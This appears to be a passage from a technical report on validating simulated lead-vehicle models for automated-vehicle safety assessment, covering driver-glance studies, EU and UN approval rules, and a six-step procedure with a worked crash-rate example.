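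Another study in the thesis measured how long drivers look away from the road at different headways, which an assessor needs to know to simulate distracted lead drivers. It extracted periods of steady following from more than 6,000 hours of driving in which cameras tracked where drivers looked. It then combined the drivers' glances away from the road with simulated emergencies to estimate the risk of a crash. At a headway of 0.7 seconds, drivers looked away for slightly shorter periods than at 3.1 seconds, which reduced the estimated risk by about 25%, but the risk was still much higher than at long headways.

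A model that sampled glances without regard to headway would therefore overestimate the risk at a headway of 0.7 seconds by about a third, a modest error compared with the tenfold ones above. A companion study found that closing speed had a stronger effect, and that drivers were far less likely to look away when they were already approaching the vehicle ahead. This supports the earlier suspicion that simulated drivers who look away at random would produce too many late stops. The figures for the shortest headways and fastest approaches are uncertain because there were few such cases, and because the data did not identify the drivers, so a few people may account for many of the cases.

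*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a useful method from vehicle dynamics for deciding whether a simplification is acceptable. The researchers started with a detailed model of a driverless race car and simplified one part at a time, such as the tyres or the steering delay. They gave the unchanged control software the same target path as on a real lap at Monza, and compared how far the simulated and real cars strayed from it. They completed over 550 runs at different distances from the car's acceleration limits, because a simplification that is harmless in gentle driving may matter near those limits.

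The study also included two versions of the detailed model, one with 10% less tyre grip and one with 10% less downforce. Both quantities are hard to measure, so the effect of changing them indicates how uncertain the detailed model already is. A simplification with a smaller effect matters little. An assessor could judge lead vehicle models in the same way, by comparing the effect of replacing the IDM with a simpler model against the effect of changing the IDM's least certain parameters by a plausible amount.

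### What the official rules require

EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to justify their simulations. The detailed requirements are in an annex to Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, as originally published in 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended that regulation in March 2026.

The annex defines validation by purpose, much as fidelity is defined above. The manufacturer has to describe the test's objective, state the fidelity level the simulation models need, and justify any mismatch with reality as "acceptable for the test objective". The annex sets no general numerical limit on the mismatch. The manufacturer chooses the measures and thresholds and has to show that the simulation meets them. Possible measures include speeds and accelerations over time, time to collision, and the moment when braking begins.

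Several other requirements bear directly on a simulated lead vehicle:

- The manufacturer must document the data behind each model, show that they cover the intended use, and describe the calibration.
- A sensitivity analysis must identify the parameters with the greatest influence on the results, for example by changing each one slightly.
- For random models, the manufacturer must report how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly.
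- The manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, and carry all three through to the final result. For the structure, the annex suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible.
- If the resulting uncertainty is large enough to matter, the manufacturer must add a safety margin.

The annex lists road-user interaction among the parts of a simulation that a manufacturer may validate, so it covers models of other drivers. How much scrutiny a model receives depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be and how strongly the model influences the automated vehicle. A lead-vehicle model would rank high on both in a test of rear-end crashes. The approval authority reviews the documentation, which the annex calls a "simulation handbook", and may run its own physical tests.

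The validation scenarios must be enough to show that the simulation will perform the same way outside them, which is very hard to do for driver models. Physics gives some reason to expect this consistency from a brake model, but car-following models that fit the same congestion data equally well can respond quite differently to a sudden slowdown.

The global rules adopted in June 2026 leave more to the manufacturer's safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods. UN News reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems covering the automated driving system's whole life. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the version for the 1958 agreement will count as adopted unless more than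 a fifth of the member countries object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document from November that covers test environments, among other subjects.

Manufacturers may also use ISO guidelines for qualifying virtual test environments. These guidelines cover the environment as a whole and exclude the validation of individual simulation models, so a manufacturer could follow them and still have no evidence that the simulated lead vehicle brakes like a real one.

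### A validation procedure

An assessor can combine these requirements with the crash-rate sum. Doing so in the right order saves the assessor from perfecting parts of the lead-vehicle model that don't affect the result.

1. Write down the conclusion, the safety measure and the size of error that would change the conclusion. Singh and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of safety measures varied widely around its average (a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1), so choosing the measure after seeing the results would make it easy to favour one design.
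2. Run the automated vehicle behind a very wide range of lead-vehicle motions, including unlikely ones, and record where it crashes or comes close. This step needs no model of how people drive.
3. Count how often real lead vehicles do those things, using recordings that played no part in fitting the model, and compare the count with the model's prediction.
4. Replay some of the recorded lead vehicles in front of the software, then repeat the runs with simulated ones, as described earlier for calibration.
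5. Change the model's most influential parameters, then replace the whole model with a different one, and see whether the conclusion survives.
6. Add a margin for the uncertainty that remains, and check the prediction against the fleet's record once the vehicles are on the road.

Suppose the conclusion is that the slower system, following at 37.5 metres, hits a braking lead vehicle fewer than five times per million kilometres. In the second step, the assessor finds that the system crashes only when the lead vehicle brakes harder than 6 m/s² and keeps braking for long enough. The assessor then searches a million kilometres of recorded following at about this speed and finds four such braking events.

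A model that predicts 0.4 events in that distance is almost certainly wrong, since it would produce four or more only about once in 1,300 tries. A model that predicts three is consistent with the recordings. However, the recordings are also consistent with any true rate from about 1.1 to 10.2 per million kilometres, at 95% confidence, and the model's agreement with the four recorded events does not narrow that range. The conclusion of fewer than five crashes is therefore unproven, even though the model's prediction and the count are both below five. A conclusion of fewer than 15 would be supported, because the whole range is below that limit.

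If the recordings contain no events of the relevant kind, the upper limit on the rate of such events is about three per million kilometres, by the same reasoning as for replayed recordings. To support a much lower rate, the assessor needs more recordings or an argument about the limits of braking, such as tyre grip. Running the simulation for longer doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the model's own rate.

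The fifth step can show that a conclusion does not need a highly accurate lead vehicle. If design A beats design B behind scripted, replayed and IDM lead vehicles, with both light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions of hard braking, the developer can be fairly confident in the ranking without knowing which lead vehicle is best. The lead vehicles must behave differently from one another in the situations where the designs fail. Three models that all lack emergency stops would give the same ranking of A and B, which could be wrong.

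The final check is the vehicles' record on the road. Under the EU rules on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must report every year whether that record is consistent with the safety assessment made before the vehicles went on sale. They must also report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios within a month if they have made changes to address a significant safety problem. For rear-end crashes, the most useful record would include how hard and how long each lead vehicle braked, and at what gap, whether or not a crash followed. The automated vehicle's sensors already measure all of this. Each hard stop without a crash then improves the estimate of f for the next version of the software, long before there are enough crashes to check the total.
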